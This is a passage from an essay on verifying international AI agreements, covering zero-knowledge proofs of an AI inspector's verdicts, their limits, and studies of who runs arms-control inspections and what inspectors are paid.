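B does not have to trust A's chips or compiler if A can prove what the inspector did. A would cryptographically commit to its code, run the jointly trained inspector on A's own computers, and send B the verdict with a zero-knowledge proof that the inspector reached it on the committed code. B would check the proof with its own software on its own machine. The proof would fail if A's equipment had changed the calculation. A would also not have to let a foreign device near its secrets.

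Such proofs are becoming practical. Proving that a large model had read a 10-million-token code base would take about 25 hours on one H100 GPU at the speed of FlashProve, Anthropic's proof system. An inspector that reasoned at length or ran the programs it was examining would need much longer proofs.

A proof of this kind works because a model with fixed weights is a long calculation. Some checks also depend on something outside the calculation, such as an expert's opinion or a laboratory experiment. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) proves that, in general, nobody can verify such checks without revealing the secret, even if both sides have plenty of computing time.

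Their proof uses a huge table of random zeros and ones. The prover claims to know a row that contains only zeros, and the verifier can look up any entry. The table has too many rows to search, so the verifier can be convinced only by looking at the prover's row, which reveals which row it is. Chiesa and colleagues compare this to testing a secret drug, where a laboratory can't test the molecule without having it.

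The outside source can solve this problem by signing its answers. Suppose a panel of experts reads A's code and signs a statement that the code is defensive. A can then prove to B that it holds a valid signature for the code it committed to, without showing B the code. But A has to let the experts see everything, and B has to trust them to sign only honest answers. This stops the regress only by having the two states choose someone they both trust, which they were trying to avoid.

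An AI inspector with an agreed set of weights avoids the need for such a panel, but the proof shows only which verdict the inspector gave. It doesn't show that the verdict was right or that A submitted all its code. Human inspectors can also give wrong verdicts, since they make mistakes and may be disloyal, and nobody can audit their minds. States have usually dealt with that by sending their own people.

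### Who should run it?

*Who Watches?* (Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, 2026) examines 99 verification mechanisms in 31 arms control agreements, using a database from Uppsala University. In agreements between two parties, the parties inspected each other in 58 of 61 mechanisms, or 95%. In agreements with more parties, they did so in 53% of mechanisms, while a body created by the treaty did the inspecting in 26% and an existing outside organisation in 21%.

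Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari (2026), who count 33 treaties in the same data, offer an explanation in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*. Two states can manage mutual inspections, but many states would struggle to coordinate hundreds of separate arrangements, and a neutral body's findings are harder to dismiss as political. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, 30 Americans lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk for 13 years and watched every truck that left. Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah.

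CargoScan, a scanner used at Soviet sites, was entirely American rather than a joint US-Soviet project, according to a correction in the Center for Humane Technology's podcast notes. A state may accept a rival's device more readily if the device measures one simple thing. Admitting an AI inspector that can read a whole code base is much more dangerous.

Agreements between two states have also had the most thorough verification. In *Trust but Quantify*, Wan, Miars and colleagues (2026) scored the 31 agreements from 0 to 100 on features such as how much access inspectors get and whether the other side can refuse them. START I, a US–Soviet treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, came first with 59, while the Biological Weapons Convention scored 19. They attribute the high scores to political symmetry, meaning that both superpowers had the same reasons to demand inspections and the same ability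 to insist on them. The scores depend on the weights they chose, and measure what verification the treaties provide for rather than how well it worked.

International bodies have been more important when one state accuses another. They ran only 21% of all the mechanisms in the Uppsala data, but carried out nine of the 13 challenge inspections, which are inspections triggered by a suspicion. They can also work well. Baker finds no known major failures in the strongest system of either type, although an earlier version of the IAEA's system repeatedly missed secret nuclear sites. The agency now also uses tips from national intelligence services.

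This record favours having the United States and China each run their own checks on the other. A draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would add an international agency that gave both governments its inspection results and monitoring data to use in their own verification. Chennery and colleagues recommend that near-term agreements prioritise direct government oversight of AI laboratories while states lay the groundwork for an international inspectorate.

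Human inspectors could start work sooner than an AI inspector. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes placing inspectors from competing countries inside AI companies to watch employees work, and argues that secrets might not leak much more than they do now. An army is less likely to accept such inspections of its weapons. Oxford Martin School's *Verification for International AI Governance* expects severe political obstacles to detailed rules for AI-enabled devices in weapons.

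An international body would also struggle to find people who could examine an AI inspector. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the pay of nuclear and chemical weapons inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn between $500,000 and $3 million. The body that enforces the chemical weapons ban already loses expertise because it limits staff to seven years of service. A neutral agency without its own engineers would have to borrow them from the companies or governments whose work it was supposed to check.
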